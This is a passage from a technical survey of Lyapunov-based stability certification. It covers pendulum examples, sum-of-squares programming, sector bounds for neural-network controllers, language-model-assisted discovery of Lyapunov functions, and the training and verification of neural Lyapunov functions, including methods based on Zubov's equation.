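2. Let ρ² = θ² + ω². Then |θ + 2ω| is at most √5·ρ and |θ| is at most ρ, so V̇ ≤ −ρ² + (√5/6)ρ⁴. This is negative as long as ρ² is positive and below 6/√5, about 2.68.
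3. The smallest eigenvalue of P is 0.691, so V ≥ 0.691ρ². If V is below 0.691 × 2.68, or about 1.85, then ρ² is below 2.68 and V is falling.

The sublevel set V < 1.85 therefore lies in the region of attraction. It includes a pendulum released at rest from any angle up to about 64 degrees.

Step 2 gives a loose bound because it replaces every θ with the larger ρ. If we keep θ² where it appears, the bound becomes V̇ ≤ −ρ²(1 − (√5/6)θ²), which restricts only the angle, and the certified level rises to 3.35. In a numerical search, V keeps decreasing at every level up to about 10.1. The size of the set we can certify with the same Lyapunov function therefore depends heavily on how tightly we bound the remainder.

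### Stable eigenvalues and large excursions

Eigenvalues determine whether displacements eventually decay, not how large they become first. Take ẋ = Ax with A = [[−1, 100], [0, −2]]. The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, exactly as they would be without the entry 100. From the start (0, 1), the second coordinate is e^(−2t) and the first is

x₁(t) = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)).

This rises to 25 at time 0.69 before it decays. The second coordinate adds 100 times its own value to the first coordinate's rate of change, and the first grows large before that contribution fades.

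For a nonlinear system, this growth can carry the state outside the region where the linear approximation is accurate. If the approximation is good only while |x₁| is below 1, an initial displacement along the second coordinate has to be smaller than 0.04 for the linear prediction to hold throughout. A designer could not infer this limit from the eigenvalues alone.

Solving the Lyapunov equation does give warning of the growth. With Q equal to the identity, the solution is P = [[0.5, 16.7], [16.7, 833.6]], whose sublevel sets are ellipses about 71 times as long as they are wide. A trajectory that starts at distance 1 from zero stays inside one of these ellipses, and so within about 71 of zero. The true worst case is about 25, so the bound is nearly three times too large.

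### Energy and LaSalle's principle

For a mechanical system, energy is the natural candidate for V. The pendulum's energy is E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, and differentiating along the motion gives Ė = −ω², so friction removes energy whenever the pendulum moves. But at the top of each swing ω = 0 and therefore Ė = 0. E thus fails the strict decrease condition, and the direct theorem proves only stability, not asymptotic stability.

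LaSalle's invariance principle closes this gap. Suppose V never increases on a closed, bounded, forward-invariant set. Then every trajectory in that set approaches the trajectories along which V stays constant for all time. (Barbashin and Krasovskii published a special case in 1952, and LaSalle the general theorem in 1960.)

To apply it to the pendulum, we find the motions that keep E constant. These must have ω = 0 at all times, so ω̇ = 0 and therefore sin θ = 0, which means the pendulum is either hanging straight down or standing upright. The upright position has energy 2, so from any start with E < 2 and |θ| < π the pendulum converges to the bottom. Stopping for an instant at the top of a swing does not prevent convergence, because gravity sets the pendulum moving again.

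| Certified set | Released at rest from up to | Pushed from the bottom at up to | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V < 1.85, simple bound | 64° | 1.36 | 5.2 |
| V < 3.35, better bound | 86° | 1.83 | 9.4 |
| V < 10, numerical check | 148° | 3.16 | 28 |
| E < 2 | just under 180° | 2.00 | 16 |

The pendulum converges from every starting point in either of the last two sets, and neither set contains the other. The energy set includes a release from 170 degrees, which is outside the set given by the quadratic V. The quadratic V proves convergence after a push from the bottom at speed 3, but the energy argument cannot because it ignores friction on the way up.

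The energy proof works for any positive amount of friction, so we need not measure the friction. However, it gives no rate of convergence and assumes a fixed rule of motion. E also does not satisfy the inequality for input-to-state stability, because it does not fall when ω = 0. With a learned policy in the loop, there may be no suitable energy function, because a motor can add energy as well as remove it.

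### Sum-of-squares programming

If neither a quadratic V nor an energy function works well, and the rule of motion f is polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial V of higher degree. For a fixed f, V̇ depends linearly on the coefficients of V, so if two functions satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, their average does too. The search is therefore convex, and a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

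Checking whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is hard, even at degree four. Sum-of-squares programming instead requires V and −V̇ to be sums of squares of polynomials, which can't be negative. This condition is stronger than nonnegativity but easy to test. Let m(x) be the list of all monomials up to some degree, such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₁x₂. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x) for some positive-semidefinite matrix Q, meaning one with no negative eigenvalue. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations. Finding positive-semidefinite matrices that satisfy linear equations is a semidefinite program, for which efficient solvers exist.

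A textbook system illustrates the certificate:

ẋ₁ = −6x₁ + 2x₂

ẋ₂ = 2x₁ − 6x₂ − 2x₂³

For V = x₁² + x₂², the decrease is

−V̇ = 12x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 12x₂² + 4x₂⁴ = 8x₁² + 8x₂² + 4(x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂²)².

Readers can check the last expression by multiplying it out, and it is positive except at zero. Since V also grows without limit as the state moves farther from zero, the system is globally asymptotically stable.

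The list of monomials grows quickly with the number of variables. In n variables there are (n + d)!/(n!·d!) monomials of degree up to d. With d = 3, which allows V to have degree 6, there are 286 monomials in 10 variables and 23,426 in 50. The symmetric matrix Q then has about 41,000 free entries in the first case and 274 million in the second. The decrease condition needs an even longer list when f is nonlinear.

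A failed search can mean that no polynomial V of that degree exists, or that one exists but fails the sum-of-squares condition. Ahmadi and Parrilo examine a two-state system of degree seven for which SOSTOOLS, a software package for such searches, finds no V at degrees 2, 4 or 6 but finds one at degree 8. The system is homogeneous, meaning that all its terms have the same degree, and a homogeneous polynomial in two variables is nonnegative exactly when it is a sum of squares. The failed search at degree 6 therefore shows that no V of that degree exists. In general, a nonnegative polynomial need not be a sum of squares, and Ahmadi and Parrilo also construct a system with a polynomial Lyapunov function of a given degree that no search at that degree can find.

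To show that V̇ ≤ 0 on a sublevel set V ≤ c rather than everywhere, we can look for a sum-of-squares polynomial s such that −V̇ − s·(c − V) is also a sum of squares. Inside the set, s·(c − V) is nonnegative, so −V̇ must be too. If both V and s are unknown, their product makes the problem non-convex, so in practice we fix one while improving the other.

### Sector bounds for neural controllers

Neither the tanh nor the ReLU function is a polynomial, so sum-of-squares programming does not apply directly to a loop with a neural controller. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each activation, the fixed function inside a unit, with bounds on its graph. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph lies between two lines through zero with slopes α and β:

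(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0.

The tanh function lies in the sector [0, 1] for all inputs v. If |v| ≤ v̄, tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1].

For a linear plant and a quadratic V = xᵀPx, the test looks for a positive-definite P and nonnegative weights λᵢ such that

V(next) − V(now) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for every state and every list of activation outputs wᵢ, apart from all zeros. Each term in the sum is nonnegative for the real network, so V must fall. Both P and the weights enter linearly, which makes this a linear matrix inequality, a convex condition of the same kind as in semidefinite programming.

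In the one-neuron loop, w = tanh x and the next state is 1.2x − w. With the sector [0, 1] the test fails. It allows w = 0, and then the state grows by a fifth. On |x| ≤ 3 the lower slope is tanh(3)/3 = 0.332. With V = x² and λ = 1.7, the left-hand side comes to

−0.124x² − 0.136xw − 0.7w²,

which is negative for all x and w except zero, so every start within 3 converges. The test continues to work on larger intervals until the lower slope reaches 0.2, at |x| = 4.9995. In this simplest case it recovers the whole region of attraction.

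If the network has several layers, the analyst chooses a range for the first layer's inputs and uses bound propagation to compute guaranteed ranges for each later layer in turn. A second matrix inequality keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the first-layer range, so the sectors remain valid at every step and the whole ellipsoid lies in the region of attraction. A wider range allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the best result.

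They applied the method to an inverted pendulum whose controller, trained by reinforcement learning, had two layers of 32 tanh units. Because the pendulum is nonlinear, they also used sectors to bound sin θ and the motor's saturation at 0.7 newton-metres. The analysis assumed that the angle stays within 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), which holds for every trajectory that starts inside the resulting ellipsoid. This proves that the trained network, without modification, makes the system asymptotically stable from any start in the ellipsoid, provided the pendulum obeys the assumed equations.

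The test is conservative because it covers every function in the sectors, not only the network's own activations. Suppose someone writes the one-neuron policy as u = −2 tanh x + tanh x. The policy is the same, but the test now covers two neurons, each of which can have any slope in its sector. In the worst case the first has the lowest slope α and the second has slope 1, so the state is multiplied by 2.2 − 2α. This is below 1 only if α exceeds 0.6, so the certified interval shrinks from |x| < 4.9995 to |x| < 1.51. In a network with many units that partly cancel, the test can fail entirely even though the loop is stable.

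Tighter descriptions of the activations recover part of the loss. For a model of a car's steering, Yin and colleagues added constraints that use each activation's slope to link its values at successive time steps. The determinant of the inverse of P rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, so the certified set's volume grew by a factor of about 1.9. The added constraints require one extra state in the analysis for every neuron.

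Sector bounds are still used. Schoellig and colleagues list them among the ways to achieve stability with neural-network models, and *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses related constraints to design a controller rather than only to check one. This method is also somewhat conservative.

### What converse theorems promise

All these searches cover a limited family of functions: quadratics, or polynomials up to some degree. The converse theorems that Kellett surveys guarantee a Lyapunov function for every asymptotically stable equilibrium, but they do not say that it belongs to a family a computer can search. For linear systems it does, since a quadratic always exists. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed in 2011 that for polynomial systems it may not, with the example

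ẋ = −x + xy

ẏ = −y

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that zero is globally asymptotically stable. If a = x²/(1 + x²), then V̇ = −2(y² − ay + a) = −2[(y − a/2)² + a − a²/4]. Since a lies between 0 and 1, V̇ is negative everywhere except at zero.

No polynomial of any degree can serve as V for this system. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, give the solution: y(t) = y₀e^(−t) and x(t) = x₀e^(−t)·exp(y₀(1 − e^(−t))). x grows while y is above 1, and it can become very large before y decays. From (10, 20), the state reaches x ≈ 66 million and y = 2 after 2.3 time units. A start at (k, 2k) leads to (e^(2(k−1)), 2). A polynomial V would have to fall between these two points, but its value grows only like a power of k at the first and exponentially in k at the second, so for large k it rises. The logarithm avoids this by turning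 exponential growth into linear growth. From (10, 20), the logarithmic V falls from about 405 to 40. Ahmadi and El Khadir extend the argument to rational functions (ratios of polynomials).

The obstruction lies far from the equilibrium. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) notes that the linearisation is asymptotically stable, so a quadratic Lyapunov function exists near zero. One such function is x² + y², which decreases wherever y < 1, except at zero, and so certifies stability in the unit disc. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem by Peet that exponentially stable polynomial systems have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded sets. An engineer who needs only a bounded region therefore loses less than the example may suggest, although the polynomial's degree can still be high.

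Researchers also use the system to test newer methods. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a motivating example for representing V with a neural network, on the box where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10. Showing that V decreases throughout that box isn't enough to certify the whole box, because the trajectory from the corner (10, 10) leaves it and reaches x ≈ 8,100 before returning.

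Ahmadi and Parrilo had conjectured that homogeneous systems are better behaved and that every asymptotically stable one has a polynomial Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a two-state cubic system. In polar coordinates it reads

ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r².

The state circles the origin, and in each half turn its distance from the origin first grows by a factor of up to 34 and then shrinks by more. In polar coordinates, the function r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) decreases along every trajectory away from the origin, which proves stability. A polynomial can't vary fast enough with the angle to do the same. Suppose P is a positive polynomial whose terms all have degree 2N, and let p(θ) be its value on the unit circle. P never increases along a trajectory only if g = p′/(2Np) satisfies g(θ)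 ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ at every angle. The difference between 1 − 5 cos 2θ and g is then nonnegative and averages 1, so its Fourier coefficient at e^{2iθ} has magnitude at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the same coefficient of g has magnitude below 1 for every N. The two coefficients must add up to that of 1 − 5 cos 2θ, which has magnitude 2.5, so no such P exists.

The system has no Lyapunov function with a convergent power series, even in a small region around the equilibrium. Its linearisation is zero, so Peet's theorem does not apply. It does have a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials, as Ahmadi and El Khadir had proved for all asymptotically stable homogeneous systems. Liu and Fitzsimmons found the counterexample with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which also drafted the arguments. They verified the work themselves and provided a proof of the main result that passes the proof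 checker Lean 4.

### Letting a language model propose the formula

If the right V may contain a logarithm or an exponential, someone has to guess its form. In *Global Lyapunov Functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to produce a complete Lyapunov function from a system's equations. Training examples are easy to make by choosing V first and then generating a system along whose trajectories V does not rise. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to build the formula for V.

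A transformer that writes a whole Lyapunov function must get both the terms and their coefficients right. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) uses a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to propose only the terms, such as x₁², x₂² and x₂²e^(x₁). A convex program then fits the coefficients, which is possible because V and V̇ are linear in them. If all 50 proposals fail, a local search adds, removes or swaps single terms. The fit covers only up to 2,000 sampled states, so the region must be checked separately afterwards.

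Fu and colleagues gave each method 300 seconds per system. They used 109 published control examples and 600 generated systems, a third of which are not polynomial and so are outside the scope of SOSTOOLS.

| Method | Published, of 109 | Generated, of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 transformer, complete formulas | 41 | 141 |
| 2024 transformer, terms only, coefficients refitted | 59 | 263 |
| SOSTOOLS | 68 | 174 |
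| Full method of Fu and colleagues | 92 | 326 |

Refitting the coefficients nearly doubled the older transformer's score on the generated systems, so its coefficients, rather than its choice of terms, caused much of its weakness. On the 400 polynomial systems alone, the new method's lead over SOSTOOLS is narrower, at 218 to 174.

Some of the counted successes are not proofs, because the acceptance procedure combines formal checks with dense sampling and numerical searches for violations. Fu and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of success. Their definition also allows V to stay constant along trajectories, so it guarantees stability but not convergence.

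Older methods can also solve some of the showcased examples. For one published system, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, the model replaced an eight-term formula with x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². The linear part is the same as the damped pendulum's, and the Lyapunov equation gives the same function for Q = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. For the textbook system in the sum-of-squares example, the model found x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, where x₁² + x₂² is enough. The 108 non-polynomial systems it solved are stronger evidence, since neither sum-of-squares program in the comparison can handle such systems and the 2024 transformer solved 60.

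*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) criticizes the transformer and reinforcement-learning methods as local searches, which may miss a formula that exists. It instead represents V as a tree of operations and uses branch-and-bound, which splits the space of possible formulas and discards the parts that cannot contain the best one. The training data are states sampled along trajectories, so even the best formula from this search still needs a proof for the states in between.

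## Training a neural network as the Lyapunov function

Sum-of-squares programs search only among polynomials, and symbolic methods only among formulas built from a fixed stock of terms or operations. A neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It can therefore match the shape of a region of attraction that no ellipsoid fits, and neither the plant nor the policy has to be polynomial. However, training is a non-convex problem. It also uses only a finite number of states, so a verifier has to check the finished network over the whole region.

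The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an architecture for V that satisfies as many of the Lyapunov conditions as possible whatever the weights are.
2. Write a loss that is positive wherever one of the remaining conditions fails.
3. Sample states from a region and adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss.
4. Search for counterexamples, meaning states where a condition still fails, add them to the samples and train again.
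5. When the search finds no more, run the verifier. If it returns a counterexample, go back to step 4. If it proves the conditions, stop.

Steps 3 to 5 form the counterexample-guided loop. Nothing guarantees that the loop ends, so experimenters often set a time limit.

### Conditions that hold for any weights

Subtracting a constant makes any network g zero at the equilibrium: V(x) = g(x) − g(0). Positivity takes slightly more work. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several constructions. The simplest is

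V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates and ε is a small positive number. The first part is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at zero. If g is an input-convex network, whose layers can only produce convex functions, V is convex too. Its sublevel sets are then convex, so they cannot follow a region of attraction with a dent in it.

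Another construction, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network or PLNet, is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖². Here G is a network that stretches the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

The farthest point on the boundary of any sublevel set is therefore at most ν/μ times as far from zero as the nearest point. Ledesma Martin and Pauli mostly used μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, so this ratio is at most 4.

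The decrease condition, V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x), is different because it depends on the plant and the policy as well as on V. In the one-neuron loop, no V can decrease at x = 4.9995, whatever its architecture, because that state is a second equilibrium. Some researchers who learn a model of the dynamics do build the condition in, by altering the model until V decreases along its trajectories. This guarantees that the model is stable, but the plant may still be unstable if its motion differs from the model's.

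The policy also has to produce the right action at the equilibrium, or the state will not stay there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, build this into the policy with

u(x) = c·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + artanh(u*/c)),

where N is a network, x* the equilibrium, u* the action needed there and c the largest action the motor can deliver. At x = x* the two network terms cancel and the output is exactly u*.

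Li and colleagues found mistakes in earlier work. The code published with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) forced the action to zero at the origin, but a vehicle following a circular path has to keep steering to stay on the circle. The origin was therefore not an equilibrium, so the Lyapunov theorem did not apply. They also found that a network published with *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* output an action of 0.37 at the origin of a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line), where it should have been zero.

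### The loss

Write x⁺ for the next state, f(x, π(x)). For each sampled state, Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the loss

β·ReLU(ρ·min(‖x‖, κ) − V(x)) + ReLU(V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ).

The first term penalises V where it is smaller than a bound that grows in proportion to the distance from zero, up to a distance κ, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The term is unnecessary if the architecture guarantees that V is positive. The second term is zero only if V falls by at least δ in one step. In continuous time the corresponding term is ReLU(∇V(x)·f(x) + δ).

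The margins exclude the simplest trivial solution, V = 0. With ρ = δ = 0, this function has zero loss at every state because it is never negative and never rises. However, the margin δ also penalizes states where V is too small to fall by δ. In the one-neuron loop with V = x² and δ = 0.01, the decrease term is correctly zero at x = 1, and it is 0.215 at x = 5.1, where V rises. At x = 0.05, V falls, but the term is still 0.0076 because V starts at only 0.0025 and cannot fall by 0.01.

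Every continuous V has this problem, since its change per step tends to zero at the equilibrium. Verifiers also have numerical trouble there, so most methods exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the check. The proof then shows only that trajectories reach a small set around the equilibrium, not that they converge to it. If the closed loop is differentiable at the equilibrium, a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linearisation can prove convergence, provided that its certified set contains that small set.

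### Searching for counterexamples

Random sampling is poor at finding violations that occupy little of the region. Projected gradient ascent is better. It starts from a random state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases V(x⁺) − V(x), pulling it back whenever it leaves the box. Researchers use the same method to find inputs that fool image classifiers.

Suppose we check V = x² for the one-neuron loop on |x| ≤ 5.1. V rises only where |x| > 4.9995, which is 2% of the box, so ten random samples have an 82% chance of missing every violation. A gradient search that starts where |x| > 2.79 climbs to the edge of the box and finds a violation. A search that starts closer to zero climbs towards zero and finds none. The chance that ten searches from random starting points all fail is about 0.2%.

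Ledesma Martin and Pauli repeat this search every ten passes of training and mix the new counterexamples with older samples. Without the older samples, correcting V in one place could spoil it in another without being noticed. Li and colleagues keep a limited-length list of the worst violations.

### Control Lyapunov functions and joint training

If the policy is fixed, even the best V can certify only the policy's existing region of attraction. To enlarge that region we have to change the policy, and most recent methods train the policy and V together.

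They look for a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. For every other state x, some action u must give V(f(x, u)) < V(x). The definition does not depend on a particular policy. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with |u| ≤ 1, the function V = x² meets this condition for |x| < 5, because a full push towards zero outweighs the growth of 0.2|x| in that range. The one-neuron policy makes V fall for |x| < 4.9995, which is nearly the whole range.

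In joint training, the decrease term depends on the weights of both networks, and gradient descent adjusts both. According to Ledesma Martin and Pauli, this often fails from random initial weights, since a random policy may make the loop unstable and then no V can fit it. They therefore train in three phases:

- The policy learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, which is the linear policy u = −Kx that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised plant.
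- V trains on this policy while the policy stays fixed.
- Both train together, and the verifier adds any counterexamples that it finds.

The imitation phase makes the result depend on a linear design, which may work only near the equilibrium. Li and colleagues argue that relying on a carefully tuned starting policy keeps certified regions small and makes the methods hard to apply to new systems.

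### Certificates that cover almost nothing

A loss of this kind measures violations, not the size of the certified region, so a correct V can have a very small certified sublevel set. If the loss applies only to states inside the set V < c, gradient descent can even remove violations by shrinking the set towards the equilibrium. Li and colleagues describe this risk when all the samples lie outside the current estimate of the region. If all the samples lie inside, the loss does not push the region to grow. In their four-state cart-pole example, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside it.

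Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add two terms to the loss. The first penalises values of V below a chosen level at sampled points on the boundary of the box. The second is the standard deviation of V over those points. Reducing this deviation helps because the certified level can be no higher than the lowest value of V on the boundary. On a square box, x₁² + x₂² can certify at most the inscribed disc. A V that was constant on the boundary could certify the whole square, but only if no trajectory left it. The decrease condition limits how close to constant V can be on the boundary.

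A fixed training box also limits the size of the certified region. Wei and colleagues' box for the cart-pole has a volume of 8.9, so no certified region could be larger than that. Ledesma Martin and Pauli try to extend the region after training. Without retraining, they check the decrease condition on successive rings around the box and stop at the first ring where the check fails. For an inverted pendulum with a PLNet as V, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821.

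### Methods from 2019 to 2024

Chang, Roohi and Gao established the pattern in 2019 for continuous-time systems. They trained a policy and a small network V together, and used a solver for nonlinear inequalities to find counterexamples and to prove that none remained. When Wei and colleagues ran this method for comparison, training did not converge in a reasonable time on systems with four or more states.

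Dai and colleagues moved to discrete time in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). Their networks used ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so they could search for violations of the Lyapunov conditions with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. They also modelled the system's dynamics with a neural network. Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to more general dynamics and reduced the computation needed for training by using gradient searches to find counterexamples.

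Earlier methods needed the certified region to be a complete sublevel set inside the training box. Yang and colleagues (2024) added a condition that no trajectory leaves the box, which lets the certified region touch the box's boundary. They also covered output feedback, in which the policy receives measurements instead of the full state, and verified the networks with bound propagation. Li and colleagues credit the added condition with wasting less of the box, but object that someone still has to choose the box.

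### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some part of the region of attraction, and its values give no indication of how much is missing. The mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a condition that identifies the whole region. Let A be an open set around zero and W a smooth function on it with W(0) = 0 and 0 < W(x) < 1 elsewhere in A. Suppose that W approaches 1 at the boundary of A, or as ‖x‖ grows without limit, and that

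∇W(x)·f(x) = −Ψ(x)·(1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive except at zero. Then zero is asymptotically stable and its region of attraction is exactly A.

We can construct such a W from the system's trajectories. Let J(x) be the integral of ‖x(t)‖² over all future time, starting from x. It is finite if the trajectory converges to zero quickly enough and infinite if the trajectory never approaches zero. Let W = tanh J, so that W goes from 0 to 1 as J goes from 0 to infinity. Along a trajectory, J falls at the rate ‖x‖², and the derivative of tanh J with respect to J is 1 − W². So W falls at the rate (1 − W)(1 + W)‖x‖², which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = (1 + W)‖x‖².

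For the system ẋ = −x + x³, with region of attraction −1 < x < 1, the integral gives J = −½ ln(1 − x²) and therefore

W(x) = x²/(2 − x²).

W is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at the two unstable equilibria, ±1. Trajectories that start near those points stay near them for a long time before returning to zero, so J grows without limit as the starting point approaches ±1. The set W ≤ 0.9 covers 97% of the interval from −1 to 1.

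### The two-stage method

Li and colleagues train V to approximate this W while the policy is still changing. Their first-stage loss has five terms:

- The zero term penalises a V that is too large at the equilibrium.
- The equation term is the squared error in Zubov's equation.
- The data term compares V(x) with tanh(a∫₀ᵀ‖x(t)‖ᵖdt + artanh V(x(T))), where a and p are constants. This replaces the infinite integral with a short simulation up to time T and uses V itself for the rest.
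- The policy term is ∇V·f with V held fixed, so reducing it changes the policy to make V fall faster.
- The boundary term asks for V = 1 on the surface of a box twice as large as the training box.

This loss also has a trivial solution, a function that is almost 1 everywhere. Such a function nearly satisfies the equation, data and boundary terms but cannot certify stability, and the zero term rules it out. Li and colleagues report that training works best with high weights on the zero and boundary terms and a fairly low weight on the equation term.

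The choice of samples is a large part of the method. Gradient steps move one batch of states into the current estimate of the region and another batch to where V is close to 1. The program occasionally simulates trajectories from inside the estimate and enlarges the training box to include every state visited by those that converge. For the double integrator, the box grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in speed.

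The second stage is a counterexample-guided loop, with a penalty that limits how far the level sets move. The verifier then has to prove that V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and that no trajectory leaves the box. Every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ therefore enters the core V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In the formally verified examples, the core is less than 0.1% of the region.

| System | States | Size of region | Best earlier method | Training time | Strongest check passed |
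| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 58 | 20 | 23 min | proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 303 | 130 | 22 min | proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | 51 min | proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | 306 | 23 min | proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 122 | 24 | 16 min | proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 74 | 15 | 15 min | proof |
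| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | 2.1 h | proof |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 19,100 | 50 | 4.8 h | counterexample search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 45 | 4.9 h | counterexample search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | none | 5.1 h | counterexample search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | 1.3 h | simulation |

The sizes are averages over five runs, in the units of each system's state. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves and those methods work in discrete time. Volume ratios also exaggerate the improvement in higher dimensions. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the previous one, which is equivalent to being about 7.3 times as wide in each of six directions. For this system, Li and colleagues proved only that one smaller sublevel set is forward-invariant. The training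 time for the twelve-state quadrotor covers only the first stage.

### Training on guaranteed bounds

The methods described so far train on individual states and leave the proof until after training. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the verifier's calculation in training. Its loss penalises a guaranteed upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition over a box of states. When that bound is below zero, the condition holds at every state in the box.

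Such bounds can be far too pessimistic. In the one-neuron loop with V = x², the next state for 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 is at most 1.2 × 2 − tanh 1 = 1.64. The simplest bound therefore allows V to rise by as much as 1.64² − 1² = 1.68, although V falls throughout the interval. For the half with 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2, the same calculation gives a bound of −0.015, which proves that V falls there. Shi and colleagues' program therefore splits boxes whose bounds are hard to improve and continues training on the pieces, which are also the starting point for the final verification.

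The resulting networks are easier to verify because training favours weights that give tight bounds. On a planar quadrotor with output feedback, Shi and colleagues report a certified region 164 times as large as the best earlier method's, verified in less than an eleventh of the time. When Li and colleagues ran the 2024 preprint's method, it certified a larger region than Yang and colleagues' method on four of the six two-state examples. It certified a smaller region on the two path-tracking examples, 15.3 against 24.1 with wide steering and 12.5 against 14.9 with narrow steering. On the cart-pole, it succeeded in only one of five runs.

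### Training for the worst disturbance

Wei and colleagues add a disturbance to the plant, ẋ = f(x, u) + Gd, and assume a known bound ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x) that may depend on the state. The matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance affects. The worst disturbance pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest, so V̇ is at most

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x).

The loss penalises this quantity, plus a margin, at sampled states farther than μ from the equilibrium. Within that distance, the disturbance can make the Lyapunov function increase, so the result is ultimate boundedness.

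They also limit the slope of V. On a bounded region, any Lyapunov function with a finite slope can be scaled down to meet this limit and remain a Lyapunov function, because multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change its sublevel sets or the sign of V̇. The limit prevents training from satisfying a fixed margin simply by making V larger. The network's structure also gives bounds on its second and third derivatives, which speed up verification.

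| System | States | Share of box certified | Linear quadratic regulator | Chang and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 72–75% | 23% | 29% |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 62–64% | 51% | 44% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 40–42% | 0.12% | 2.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5.4% | 0.19% | no convergence |

The ranges cover networks with two to four layers, so extra layers add little. Wei and colleagues also verified a planar quadrotor with six states and a robot arm with eight. They report verification times for all six systems but no training times.

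### When a quadratic function does better

Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained neural policies with several forms of V, including a plain quadratic one, for two systems with two states each. The areas, given before and after the ring-by-ring extension, are averages over five runs. The time includes training and verification.

| System | V | Area before | Area after | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
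| Inverted pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Inverted pendulum | quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Path tracking | quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

For path tracking, once the region extends beyond the training box, the quadratic V certifies more than twice the area that the network does, in half the time. A network that fits the training box closely may have a poor shape outside it. Even with a PLNet, more flexibility can shrink the extended region. In single runs on the pendulum with μ fixed at 0.5, the extended area was 1,511 with ν = 1 and 232 with ν = 16.

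Building positivity into the network did not by itself help it pass the verifier sooner. On the pendulum, an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average, and the same kind of network needed 9.4 with the ReLU and ‖x‖₁ terms that enforce positivity. The PLNet passed in the first round in all five runs.

The pendulum areas include the same physical position several times because the training box allows angles up to 12 radians, nearly two full turns, in either direction.

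### What a low loss leaves unproved

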